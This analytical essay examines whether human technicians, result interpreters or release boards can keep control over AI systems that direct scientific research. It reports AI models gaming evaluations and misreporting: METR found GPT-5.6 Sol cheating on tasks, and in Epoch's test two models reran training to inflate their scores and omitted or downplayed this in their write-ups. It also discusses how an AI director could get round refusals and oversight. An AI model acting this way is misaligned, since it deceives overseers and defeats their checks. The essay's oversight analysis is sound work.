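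The people who ran the experiments also had the raw data. Robin's analysis found that ripasudil increased the cells' uptake of beads 7.5-fold, while a human analysis put the increase at 1.75-fold. Both analyses found an increase, but a reader who saw only the larger figure would think the drug had a much stronger effect.

People also decide when to stop Robin's cycle, which continues until they are satisfied with a drug candidate. In Nature Asia's *AI research assistants that may accelerate scientific discovery* (2026), the teams behind Robin and Co-Scientist both emphasise that a scientist would always be in the loop. Robin currently needs one because it cannot carry out experiments itself. Once someone connects such a system to a robotic laboratory, a scientist will stay in the loop only if people choose to keep one there.

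### What an executor can see

An executor passes one of the tests of leverage better than most choosers do, because she has information that the AI did not select. She can see a cloudy tube or a plate with no colonies before any data file exists. In Ginkgo's first three rounds, GPT-5 received little more than the amount of protein each recipe made, while the staff could see which solutions were going wrong. The staff gave up part of that advantage in the fourth round, when they started sending GPT-5 raw readings, liquid-handling errors and reagent lot numbers.

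However, a technician mostly sees the materials, and the danger may lie in the purpose. Suppose one technician at the institute gets an order to grow a harmless bacterium, another to test how well it survives drying, and a third to compare sprayer nozzles. A crop-protection project might need all three tasks, but so might a programme that the board would never allow. Each technician could inspect her own work carefully and find nothing wrong. Calling them accomplices is misleading, since an accomplice normally knows what the crime is.

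Outside suppliers see even less. Ginkgo outsourced large-scale production of its DNA to another company, Genewiz, which is ordinary practice. Genewiz could check the order for dangerous sequences, but it couldn't necessarily tell from the order that an AI was designing the experiments, or what the next order would be.

The institute could help by showing every technician the whole sequence of experiments and the reason for each one, but the AI would write those reasons. The number of experiments is also a problem. The Red Queen Bio scientists handled 57 variations in the whole project, few enough to think about each one, whereas Ginkgo's laboratory averaged about 200 recipes a day. Ginkgo's staff also had GPT-5's notebooks, which explained its reasoning in plain English, but the notebooks had a great many entries too.

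### Refusing alone, refusing together and stopping a machine

How much a single refusal achieves depends on whether anybody else can do the job. Suppose that each of five technicians would recognise and refuse a dangerous experiment one time in five. If the experiment has five steps, and each step needs a different technician whom nobody can replace, the chance that at least one of them refuses is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. If any of the five could do the whole job, and a refused job passes to the next person, the experiment is stopped only if all five refuse, and the chance of that is 0.2⁵, or about 0.03%.

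Having more technicians at the bench adds safety when the work needs all of them, but reduces it when they can stand in for each other, even though they are equally alert in both cases. In the second case, an AI director that assigns the jobs could offer the work to one technician after another until someone accepts it, without having to persuade anybody.

Collective refusal is a remedy for substitution. If the five agree that nobody will take a job that a colleague has turned down, the first refusal is final, and the chance of stopping the experiment rises from 0.03% to 20%. If all five also look at every job before anyone starts, it returns to 67%. They would have a further advantage that this arithmetic leaves out, because technicians who compare their orders may recognise a sequence that none of them could see alone. The figures assume that they judge independently, though. If all five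 read the same reassuring description, they will tend to miss the danger together, and extra readers add little. (They also need to be able to afford a refusal, which the arithmetic takes for granted.)

A machine does not object to the work it is given, so somebody has to stop it from outside. *Autonomous labs are running science experiments 24/7* (Sisson, 2026) describes the A-Lab in Berkeley, where robots mix, bake and scan new materials through the night with nobody present. If a rack jams, a sample spills or an ingredient runs out, the work halts and a graduate student gets an alert. The student can log in from bed, check the lab's cameras and try to fix the fault, or presumably leave everything switched off.

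However, the A-Lab halts because of mechanical trouble. If nothing jammed, an experiment with an objectionable purpose would run until morning without waking anyone. To stop it, a person would have to know about it, have access to the controls and be willing to interrupt every other experiment on the same equipment. Even then, the AI director could run the experiment elsewhere if it had access to a second laboratory. Scientific American reports that since March 2026 researchers anywhere have been able to submit experiments to Ginkgo's robots from $39 a run. A director with a budget and permission to place orders might therefore not need the institute's own equipment for long.

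### How much of the role machines can take over

*Ginkgo co-founder Reshma Shetty on autonomous labs, AI-designed experiments* (Buntz, 2026) reports Shetty's estimate that people at the bench still do 99% of science. She sells an automated alternative, so the figure partly describes her market, but it suggests that most AIs that direct research will depend on people to carry out their experiments for some time.

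Laboratories that look fully automatic often depend on people. *AI for Science in Space* (2026), a review of automated experiments on Earth and in orbit, describes a robotic campaign that tested 143 conditions over 111 days, in which people still did the preparation, imaging and biological validation. In another system, someone had to replace the used vials every day.

Several of the tasks that people kept at Ginkgo are already moving to machines. Ginkgo's staff wrote all the instructions for the robots because the team had chosen not to let GPT-5 do it. In *Self-Building Labs* (2026), published eight months later, GPT-6 Astra wrote the experimental workflows and called the tools that control the equipment. *Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories* (2026) describes a system in which every block of commands must pass a simulation before it reaches the robots.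 The simulation replaces a careful technician's check that the commands will work, but a technician might also ask what they are for.

Robots don't have to match people to replace them. Red Queen Bio and a robotics firm called Robot on Rails built a robot that takes a cloning protocol in plain English and carries it out. In a trial, the robot produced about a tenth as many colonies as scientists did, but it measured a 2.13-fold improvement from one of GPT-5's protocols, compared with 2.39-fold by hand. When an AI director is choosing between two protocols, the comparison matters more than the number of colonies. This was a single comparison, so it shows only that a robot with a much lower yield can sometimes be good enough.

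In Google's recent work, people were more involved when the research required more hands-on work. Schmidgall (2026), in *Accelerating Scientific Research with Gemini in the Real-World*, describes connecting Co-Scientist to a semi-automated reactor that grows materials from vapour. The system designed a safer way to make an MXene, a type of very thin layered material. The reactor produced something with a similar structure, but the team has yet to confirm its atomic arrangement. According to TechFeed, a Japanese technology site, people led the materials work and gave 25 rounds of feedback, collaborated with the system on the biology, and left it to do the computer science alone.

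In a separate test, Co-Scientist adapted recipes for three semiconductors to the laboratory's constraints within minutes, and all three grew successfully at the first attempt. Failed attempts are a nuisance, but they also bring people back to the plan. Correcting a recipe 25 times gives someone 25 chances to ask where the work is going, instead of the one they would have had if it had worked at once.

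At Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, Ross King's group has upgraded its robot scientist Eve with language models and automated reasoning. *AI scientist autonomously generates and validates new biological discoveries* (Wik, 2026) describes a closed loop in which the system identifies questions about brewer's yeast, recommends experiments, and evaluates and learns from the results. King says that people remain essential for setting research priorities, interpreting the wider significance of results and overseeing the ethics, but he doesn't list carrying out experiments. *Scaling Science* (2026) goes further and treats whoever carries out the experiments as replaceable, since the "experimental unit" that receives an objective can be a scientist or a robot.

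Automating tasks also lowers the chance that somebody refuses to do one. If robots take over four of the five steps that needed different technicians, that chance falls from 67% to 20%. The remaining technician would probably be the one who loads the plates. She can stop the whole laboratory by not turning up, but she can't remove one recipe from a plate of 78.

### Delay, witnesses and direction

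An AI that directs research also works more slowly when people carry out its experiments. At Ginkgo, GPT-5 needed about an hour to analyse a set of results and propose the next experiments. In the Red Queen Bio project, where people did the work, each experimental cycle took a day or two. The scientist or the board can use that time to question the purpose of the next batch, but if they don't, the same programme just takes longer.

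The people who carry out experiments are also witnesses who know, without relying on the AI's account, which experiments took place, what went into them and what the first readings were. This can matter even when they have carried out every order, because a technician who saw nothing wrong in March may realize in June what she was making. A board that wants an independent source could ask her. An automated laboratory keeps logs, which may be more complete than her memory, but someone has to think to read them, and the AI director must not be able to edit them.

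A technician who refuses an experiment can block it but has very little say in what replaces it. With 190 other proposals waiting, the AI can fill the slot the same afternoon, perhaps with something similar. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that a system may carry out a protocol correctly, produce a valid measurement and still ask the wrong research question. A technician on such a project would have no particular moment to object, because nothing at her bench would be wrong. If she refused every dangerous order for a year, the institute would be safer, but the AI would still have designed everything she agreed to do.

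## The view that interpreting the results is what counts

On this view, an AI can propose any experiment and robots can carry it out, as long as people decide what the research has established. Given a table of readings or a photograph of stained cells, a person would decide whether the drug worked, whether the difference was noise, and whether the next experiment should build on the result.

### Discovery and justification

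Philosophers of science have long separated how people arrive at an idea from how they show that it is true. In 1938, Hans Reichenbach called these the context of discovery and the context of justification. The chemist August Kekulé said that he thought of benzene's ring structure while dreaming of a snake biting its own tail. Chemists could test the structure without having to assess the dream.

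Duede (2022), in *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery*, makes the same argument about neural networks, whose inner workings even their builders mostly can't interpret. This opacity is a problem if scientists treat a network's output as a finding, because they can't examine the reasons behind it, but it does little harm if they only use the output to decide where to look.

One of Duede's examples comes from knot theory. Mathematicians suspected that a knot's geometry was related to its algebraic properties but didn't know how. They trained a network to predict an algebraic quantity, the signature, from geometric ones, and it was right about 78% of the time, where chance would give 25%. They found that its predictions depended mostly on three of the geometric quantities and wrote a conjecture about them. Then they built counterexamples, revised the conjecture, and proved the revised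 version. The proof doesn't depend on the network. In Duede's other example, a network forecast the locations of earthquake aftershocks much better than the existing theory did. Geophysicists compared its forecasts with known physical quantities and found three that explained most of the pattern. They could then defend a better theory on physical grounds.

If an AI research director worked like this, the scientist at the institute wouldn't need to know why it proposed an experiment. But Duede's argument holds only if people justify the claim by means distinct from those that produced it. In both examples, people wrote and tested the conjecture or theory themselves. An AI director usually also designs the test, processes the data and drafts the conclusion, so its opacity extends to the justification.

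Interpreting the results also protects people only against false claims. An AI director could steer the institute with true claims, and even an interpreter who never made a mistake would approve them all.

### How much evidence is enough

Interpreters also have influence because they decide when the evidence is good enough. In *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953), the philosopher Richard Rudner argued that this decision is partly ethical. Evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so whoever accepts one must judge that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it must be depends on how bad a mistake would be. We should want stronger evidence that a drug doesn't contain a lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles isn't defective.

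Let A be the harm from accepting a false claim and R the harm from rejecting a true one. Accepting a claim is the better choice when the probability that it is true exceeds A/(A + R). Suppose the institute's AI reports that a modified bacterium can't survive outdoors, and everyone agrees that the evidence makes this 90% likely. If wrongly accepting the claim is four times as harmful as wrongly rejecting it, the threshold is 80% and the scientist should accept. If it is 99 times as harmful, the threshold is 99% and she should ask for more tests. She can therefore hold up the programme without disputing any measurements.

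Another philosopher, Richard Jeffrey, objected in 1956 that scientists needn't accept or reject a hypothesis. They can report its probability and leave the decision to whoever has to act on it. If so, much of the interpreter's power belongs to the people who make the release decision. Rudner had anticipated this objection, arguing that settling on a probability of 90% itself means accepting a claim on incomplete evidence.

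Heather Douglas strengthened this reply in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000) by looking at how researchers produce their data. Pathologists examined the same slides of rat livers three times to see whether dioxin causes cancer, and they disagreed about which slides showed tumours. Calling a borderline slide cancerous risks a false alarm, and calling it healthy risks missing a real danger. The choice affects every statistic that follows. If an AI labels the slides, it sets part of the standard of evidence before the scientist sees any results.

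METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, ran into a similar choice with GPT-5.6 Sol. METR estimates a model's time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, at which the model succeeds half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on some of the tasks. Counting those attempts as failures, which is METR's standard rule, gives a time horizon of about 11 hours. Discarding them gives 71 hours, and counting them as successes gives more than 270. The model's behaviour is the same in all three cases. (The data are also thin, and the 95% interval around the middle figure runs from 13 hours to 11,400.)

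### The A-Lab's new materials

The best-known dispute over what an automated experiment showed concerns the A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley. In *Nature* in 2023, Nathan Szymanski and colleagues reported that it had made 41 of 58 targeted new compounds in 17 days. To identify each powder, the A-Lab fired X-rays at it, and software compared the resulting pattern of peaks with the one expected from the predicted crystal. If the software estimated that the target made up more than half of the powder, the attempt counted as a success. If not, the laboratory could try another recipe. The software's interpretation therefore determined both the count of 41 and what the robots did next.

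In 2024, chemists including Robert Palgrave and Leslie Schoop re-analyzed the A-Lab's results in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* and concluded that the lab had discovered no new materials. The predictions had assigned every element its own positions in the crystal, but in real materials different elements often share positions. The chemists judged that about two thirds of the claimed successes were probably known compounds with this kind of disorder. They also found that the automated fitting of X-ray patterns wasn't yet reliable.

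Gerbrand Ceder, who led the Berkeley team, conceded that a person could fit the data better but defended the laboratory's achievements. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI systems that do research, cites the episode as evidence that "success" depends on trustworthy characterisation of the product.

The critics changed what other chemists believed about the 41 compounds without making any powders themselves. They could do this because they had the diffraction data, knew a great deal of solid-state chemistry, and didn't depend on the Berkeley team for their jobs. But their criticism took effect months after the robots had finished, and the A-Lab kept running.

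### What people found when they checked AI reports

Kosmos, a system made by Edison Scientific, analyses a dataset to meet an objective, both supplied by a scientist. It works for up to 12 hours, running an average of 42,000 lines of code and reading 1,500 papers, and then writes three or four reports in which every statement cites an analysis or a publication. Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025), in *Kosmos*, asked expert scientists to confirm or refute 102 statements from three of these reports. The scientists didn't see Kosmos's code or the papers it had cited, so they had to repeat the analysis or search the literature themselves.

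They confirmed 79.4% of the statements overall, including 85.5% of those based on data analysis and 82.1% of those based on the literature, but only 57.9% of those that combined the two into an interpretation. These percentages fit counts of 47 out of 55, 23 out of 28 and 11 out of 19. With only 19 interpretive statements, the true rate for that group could plausibly be between about 36% and 77%. Edison employees also chose the reports. Still, the gap is consistent with Kosmos being better at calculating than at interpreting the results.

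In one run, Kosmos analyzed measurements from the brains of mice that researchers had cooled, and largely reproduced the original team's unpublished analysis. Nine of its top 15 metabolites matched the team's, and the sizes of the changes were almost exactly the same. It correctly identified signs that the brain was recycling nucleotides, the building blocks of DNA and RNA. But it also ruled out that the brain was making more of them from scratch. Establishing that would have required a different experiment, because the dataset recorded how much of each substance was present and not how fast the brain was producing it.

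Kosmos's errors look like honest mistakes, but *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by the research group Epoch AI in which the models' reports were misleading. Epoch gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 3,000 hours of graphics processor time each and asked them to invent a method for training a language model. The target was the improvement that people had achieved with SDPO, a recent technique in which a model learns from its own mistakes. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper or had internet access.

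On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain. That fell to 15% after Epoch accounted for the method's slower training and excluded the gain from repeated runs. Fable 5's method gave no improvement. Both models had repeated nearly identical training runs until random variation produced a better score, and their transcripts show that they recognised this would falsely inflate their results. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up. Sol left its reruns out of its write-up. Both models also overstated the originality of their methods.

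Reruns can make a useless method look good. If scores vary randomly from run to run with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will be about 1.5 points above the mean on average. A reader who sees only the best score can't distinguish this from a real gain of 1.5 points. Epoch's staff could tell the difference because they had the transcripts and the other runs.

In a third study, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the central questions of two unpublished papers and gave each to an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when a model for tabular data receives data unlike what it has seen before. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of model use and additional credit for experiments. For each question, a researcher who had helped answer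 it in the original paper then reviewed the agent's paper as if for a leading conference. On a scale from 1 to 6, the personas paper got a 2 and the other got a 1, both clear rejections.

The agents did all the engineering, and Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that they had hidden or misrepresented data. The agents failed mostly through poor judgement. They tested good hypotheses on small, artificial datasets, got negative results, and dropped the hypotheses. One agent tried a few signals from inside a model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal could work. Viet Nguyen, the reviewer, called this a "proof by example" fallacy.

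These results come from two papers, and the reviewers knew they were reading an AI's work and had their own answers to compare it with. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software had similar problems. AI reviewers had spotted many of the same faults during the work, and the agents' own review tool never recommended acceptance in 15 rounds. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. The AI reviewers had no power to make them change course, and even correct criticism had little effect.

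Epoch's staff needed the records of what the models had run. Without knowing the subject well, Nguyen could have read every record in the other study and still missed the fault. To catch both kinds of failure, an interpreter needs the records, good knowledge of the subject, and time to use them.

### The ladder of checks

Interpreters rarely rely on their own judgement alone. Ding and colleagues rank the available checks in eight tiers. Formal verifiers, programs that check a mathematical proof step by step, rank highest, followed by executable tests and physical measurements. The bottom three tiers cover human judgement, weak signals and the opinion of another model.

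| Check | What it can settle | What people still have to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | Whether the conclusion follows from the definitions and assumptions | Whether the formal statement is the one they meant |
| Executable test | Whether a program passes or what it scores | Whether the score measures what they care about, and how many attempts came before it |
| Physical measurement | What an instrument recorded from this sample | What the reading means |
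| Opinion of a person or model | Whether that reader finds the claim convincing | Whether the reader is right |

Human judgement is so low on the ladder that it poses a problem for this view. Kirgis and colleagues recall that when NeurIPS, a large AI conference, sent the same papers to two committees, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. About half of the accepted papers would have been rejected in a rerun. A model's opinion may be no better. When ChemCrow, a chemistry agent, used GPT-4 to evaluate its work, GPT-4 couldn't reliably tell correct results from flawed ones. A human interpreter therefore probably uses her authority best by insisting on a check from higher up the ladder instead of trusting her impression of a report.

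Whether she can do that depends on what the AI's developers release. Ding and colleagues examined 24 systems, most of which do research on AI itself, and found that developers had released the code for 83% of them but the random seeds or execution traces for only 38%. A seed fixes the random choices a program makes, and a trace records its steps. An outsider who has only the code can rerun the system but may not get the result in the paper, and she won't see discarded runs like the ones Epoch found. Two thirds of the systems came with a description of how the developers had selected the results to report, but only 38% came with a description of any method for checking whether a finding was new.

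One person coded the papers. A second coder, who read only the abstracts of ten papers, agreed with 90% of the judgements about released material but only 60% of those about selection and novelty. Ding and colleagues didn't test whether the released code works, so the 83% figure may overstate how much an outsider could rerun.

The survey's other main finding concerns nine systems that use their results to choose the next experiment. Seven of them rely on an internal score, and for an eighth the only evidence is its developers' word. Only CAMEO, a materials system that predates language-model agents, uses a physical measurement to choose the next experiment. ChatBattery, a system that designs battery materials, uses laboratory tests only to confirm its final candidate, after internal checks have already ruled out others.

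### A proof that a computer has checked

Machines have replaced human interpreters most in formal proof. In October 2026, OpenAI announced a computer-checked proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. The proof is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. OpenAI gave it to a committee of five outside experts, chaired by the physicist David Gross, and the committee kept it private while checking it. In November the committee accepted the proof and released the Lean version.

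Lausson (2026) reports in *Sous pression des mathématiciens, les physiciens chargés de vérifier la preuve secrète* that the accompanying explanation in ordinary mathematical prose ran to 1,147 pages. The committee did not have to follow the argument through those pages to know whether it was valid, because a computer could determine that using Lean. The committee concentrated instead on whether the definitions and the statement of the theorem matched the standard ones in physics and mathematics.

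The formal theorem that OpenAI had offered as the test of its claim was "a bit too weak" to show that the theory was Yang–Mills theory, as Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) explain in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*. The committee wrote stronger tests, which the submission passed. It also found that OpenAI's material didn't properly credit the earlier work on which the construction rests. A proof checker can't detect improper credit, because a proof's validity doesn't depend on who had the idea first.

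The committee had real authority over the interpretation. It knew the subject, had the formal proof as well as OpenAI's description of it, and could set a new test and withhold acceptance until the submission passed. A less expert committee might have approved a valid proof of a weaker theorem.

It is easy to write down the wrong theorem. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about computer-checked mathematics, gives a two-line example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem: no natural numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. In Lean the natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Lean still accepts it as well-formed, although nobody could prove it in Lean.

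The opposite mistake, a statement that is true but says too little, is more dangerous because it does have a proof. OpenAI published 722 mathematics papers in October, 290 of them with Lean code. In about 38 of those 290, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem at all. OpenAI never said that it did, but a reader who saw only that the paper came with a Lean proof could easily assume so. One of these papers proves a conjecture in algebra that had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is one of the paper's corollaries.

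Checking a statement can be a large job in itself. The company Axiom has formally proved the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of all finite symmetries. The definitions needed to state the theorem take about 5,600 lines of code. The post's author hasn't met anyone who claims to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the 26 exceptions in the list. The best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it. That helps rule out accidental errors, which would probably have made the theorem false, but it is less reassuring if whoever wrote the definitions wanted an easier theorem.

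Very little research outside mathematics and computing can use this kind of check. Nobody can prove in Lean that a drug reduces scarring in a human liver, although Lean could check some of the mathematics behind the claim.

### When interpretation changes nothing

At the institute, the AI gives the scientist a one-page summary of each finished experiment. Suppose that 30% of the drugs it tests work. The AI writes a favourable summary for 95% of the drugs that work and for 80% of those that don't, perhaps because it reports the best of several runs. A favourable summary then raises the probability that a drug works only from 30% to 34%. Whether the scientist signs every summary or rejects every one, the experiments have hardly affected her decisions. Her role is therefore nominal, and reading all the summaries twice would not change that.

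If she can order one independent measurement that is right 90% of the time, a positive result raises the 34% to 82% and a negative one lowers it to 5%, so her verdict now depends on the drug. Access to the raw data may help as much. It helped when people re-analysed Robin's data and found a much smaller effect. But raw data can't show what the experiment didn't measure, such as how fast the mouse brains were making nucleotides. Ordering a measurement is a small part of the choosing role, so an interpreter with no say over experiments will sometimes be unable to settle the question.

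She also needs the programme to pause while she interprets each round of results. In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, the personas agent had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on its approach after five. The team required the agents to wait 48 hours before writing, but an AI subagent could waive the wait if it judged the exploration sufficient. Humans gave their verdict days later, when all they could do was reject the finished paper. A person who interpreted the results after each round could have told the agent to use a larger dataset or return to its first hypothesis. When an AI finishes experiments faster than she can read about them, she may be under pressure to let the next round start before she has finished interpreting the last.

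Even when the data are good and the programme waits for her verdict, an interpreter has less control over an AI with its own aims than over one that just makes mistakes. Her verdict decides what people believe, but it doesn't change what the AI has learned. The two models in Epoch's test knew that their reruns would inflate their scores, whatever their write-ups implied. Similarly, an AI director that wants to find out whether a bacterium survives drying has its answer as soon as the measurement arrives. The interpreter can mark the claim as unsupported, and other people may then not act on it, but the AI can still use the result to plan its next 200 proposals.

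## The view that deciding on publication and deployment is what counts

On this view, people can let an AI director run the rest of the research loop at any speed, provided that they keep strict control over release. The results of an experiment have little effect on anyone outside the institute until they leave the laboratory. For example, a useless drug harms no patients while it is off the market, and criminals can't use a method for breaking encryption to steal money while it stays on a secure server.

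Release decisions are also rare. The institute's AI drafts about 10,000 proposals a year, and the laboratory runs about 500 experiments. If one experiment in 50 produces something worth publishing or selling, the board has ten decisions a year and can spend five weeks on each. The scientist who chooses experiments would have 12 minutes per proposal, even if she did nothing else. She would also have to judge each proposal from a forecast, while the board can examine a finished result.

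Le Cong counts safety and efficacy rules among the human checks on a rogue AI, but told GEN that it is still unclear how companies should record an AI's role in their experiments and report it to regulators. A regulator might therefore approve a product without knowing that an AI had directed the research.

### Publishing, selling and using a result in-house

A release can take three forms, and a board that controls one may have no say over the others. Publication makes a result available to anyone, through a journal, a preprint, a conference talk or a file on a public server. It is very hard to reverse, and an author rejected by one outlet can try another. Deployment sometimes needs legal permission. For example, before a company can sell a drug, a body specified by law must approve it. Internal use means that an organisation applies its own discovery to its work, which it can do without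 telling outsiders.

Organisations can deploy many things, including most software, without anyone else's permission. A board that an organisation employs can therefore be only as strict as the organisation allows.

### The attack on HAWK

Cryptography is a good test of control over publication, because an attack on a code is pure information. HAWK is a digital signature scheme, a method for proving who sent a message, designed to withstand quantum computers. Its designers entered it in a process run by NIST, the US standards institute, where it survived two years of expert review.

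Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how the company's model Claude Mythos Preview found a much faster attack on HAWK in about 60 hours, for roughly $100,000. The researcher working with it wasn't an expert in this kind of cryptography and mostly gave advice on project management. HAWK's security depends on disguising a very regular lattice, a grid of points in many dimensions. Daniël van Gent and Ludo Pulles had already proved that a certain kind of symmetry in the lattice would let an attacker work in about half as many dimensions, but Mythos found a usable symmetry of that kind when they had not.

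The Hacker News (2026) reports that the estimated work to break HAWK-256, a small version that exists for researchers to attack, fell from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of 67 million. A 96-core server can now recover a working key in under four hours. For HAWK-512, which was a serious candidate, the estimate fell from 2¹⁵⁰ to 2¹⁰⁸, which is still far beyond any computer.

Anthropic showed the attack to HAWK's designers in June and shared advance copies of its research with the US government and industry partners. On 28 July it published the full method, with code for the small version. According to the security firm Qtonic Quantum Research Team (2026), a cryptographer confirmed the result within about five hours, and the designers withdrew HAWK about 17 hours after the announcement. They could have restored HAWK's security by doubling its parameters, but that would have made it too inefficient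 to compete.

This release went about as well as a release can. Nobody was using HAWK, so publishing the attack put no one's data at risk, and HAWK's designers had had weeks to check the attack. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted in Willison (2026), argued that there was hardly a better time for AI to get good at breaking codes, since the world is still deciding which new ones to adopt.

Secrecy probably wouldn't have lasted long anyway. *AI Broke a NIST Candidate. Not Your Encryption* (2026) reports that a separate team used GPT-5.6 to attack HAWK by a different mathematical route. Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) adds that later the same week similar results came from a human, who may have known about Anthropic's attack by then.

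Even here, the final check before publication was not fast. The attack on HAWK was easy to verify because anyone could run it and see whether the key worked. In the same release, Anthropic described an attack on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type, but nobody can run that attack from start to finish. Mythos found it in a week, and two researchers then needed nearly a month to be confident that it was right. At that rate, a laboratory whose AI made one such discovery a week would need about eight people checking full time. With fewer, it would have to let unchecked results accumulate or relax its standard for publishing them.

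### Weaknesses in encryption that people use

Anthropic ended its July announcement by asking what researchers should do if a model broke a system already in use. By December, Anthropic and OpenAI had both found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet.

Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) wrote in a joint statement on 5 December that their researchers had found the weaknesses separately while testing unreleased models, and had promptly told the US government. The companies said they had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods or the exact dates of discovery. Three days earlier, US agencies had announced that such discoveries existed but posed no "immediate and widespread threat", as Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds*. The National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the US government, urged operators of sensitive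 government systems to move quickly to quantum-resistant encryption, which doesn't share the weaknesses.

The agency had apparently also tried to stop the research. Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters story, cites two unnamed sources as saying that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic paused AI-powered cryptography research at the NSA's request. One says Anthropic's pause began in October. The joint statement doesn't mention a pause, and VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, writes that it is unclear whether all the companies complied. According to Reuters, the NSA is also considering security clearances for people who do such work and a right to see significant findings first. Reuters couldn't establish whether these would be formal rules or who would enforce them.

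Shafi Goldwasser, a Turing Award-winning cryptographer at MIT, published the best-known argument against a pause the day before the joint statement. Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, accepts that researchers should be careful about disclosing weaknesses in systems that people use, particularly when defenders need time to respond. But she separates care in disclosure from slowing discovery. Codes earn trust by surviving attacks, and other countries and laboratories can find the same mathematics. (Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, and the article discloses this.)

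Her proposal relies almost entirely on the release decision for restraint. Whether that is enough depends on how long a secret lasts compared with how long the defence takes. Anthropic and OpenAI expect to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027, up to seven months after the statement. If rivals are equally likely to rediscover a weakness in any month, and rediscovery takes a year on average, the secret has a 56% chance of lasting seven months. If rediscovery takes three months on average, the chance is 10%. The companies' silence would help in either case, but they could hardly rely on it in the second.

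An announcement that withholds a method can still help others find it sooner. Léo Ducas, one of HAWK's designers, told Leiden University that the last step is often easier than finding the right direction, because "you know where you want to go". In a post that Tsai (2026) reproduces in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, Matthew Prince, who runs the internet company Cloudflare, says that he has been briefed and advises people to worry about anything that uses RSA or elliptic curves. Those are the two main families of older public-key encryption, so his advice doesn't narrow the search much, but a rival now knows that it is worth searching. The governments and companies still had to say something, because people wouldn't replace their encryption quickly without a reason.

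The NSA evidently wasn't satisfied with controlling publication. VandeHei reports that intelligence officials feared China might steal the work from the companies, and nobody can steal a result that a laboratory hasn't found. Asking for a pause intervenes in the choice of what to research, because a pause stops the experiments as well as the papers. Critics object that it loses time. One of Reuters' sources put the loss at Anthropic at nearly two months, and noted estimates that Chinese models are only 90 days behind American ones. The security expert Christopher Soghoian told Reuters that there is no way to keep "a monopoly over math".

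### The bird flu papers

In 2011, a dispute arose over publishing research on a virus that scientists had already made. Ron Fouchier's group in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's in Wisconsin had each altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which researchers use as stand-ins for people. The World Health Organization knew of just under 600 human cases of H5N1, about 60% of them fatal, but the virus very rarely passed from one person to another.

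Fouchier's group submitted its paper to *Science*, and Kawaoka's group submitted its paper to *Nature*. In December 2011 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government, recommended that the journals publish the general findings but leave out the details that would let others repeat the work. The board could only advise, and Fouchier had already described his results at a conference in Malta that September. The journals agreed to wait while officials looked for a way to give the full details to scientists who needed them.

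In March 2012 the board reversed its position, voting unanimously to support full publication of Kawaoka's revised paper and 12 to 6 to support Fouchier's. The revised papers made the danger look less immediate. Fouchier explained, for instance, that ferrets that caught the virus through the air hadn't died of it. Knowing the mutations might help laboratories recognise a dangerous strain in birds. Officials had also found no practical way to share the details with only the right people. Both papers were published by the end of June.

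Critics of the reversal could say that the board gave in to pressure from flu researchers, and defenders could say that it responded to better information. Either way, redaction was hard to sustain because many people might misuse the details, many others might need them, and the two groups were hard to tell apart. Redaction is easier in the encryption case because users can replace a broken code without learning how to break it, whereas a surveillance laboratory can't look for mutations that haven't been disclosed to it.

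The Dutch government insisted that Fouchier obtain an export licence before sending his paper to *Science*. He objected but applied, and got one in April 2012. The government could have made publication a crime by refusing the licence, a power the American board did not have.

None of these decisions reduced the danger if a virus escaped from the two laboratories' freezers. The measures that reduced the hazard applied earlier in the research. Flu researchers agreed in January 2012 to stop this kind of experiment for 60 days, and the pause lasted about a year. In March the US government told its agencies to review certain dangerous projects they funded, including ones still at the proposal stage. If an AI director had designed the ferret experiments, a release board would still have met only after technicians had made the virus.

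### How drug approval binds

Drug approval is much harder to bypass. In the United States, a company may not sell a new drug until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves it, and most countries have a similar law. If the FDA refuses or hasn't decided, the drug stays off the market. Inaction therefore favours the gatekeeper, whereas in the bird flu dispute it favoured the authors, because the papers would have appeared if nobody had acted.

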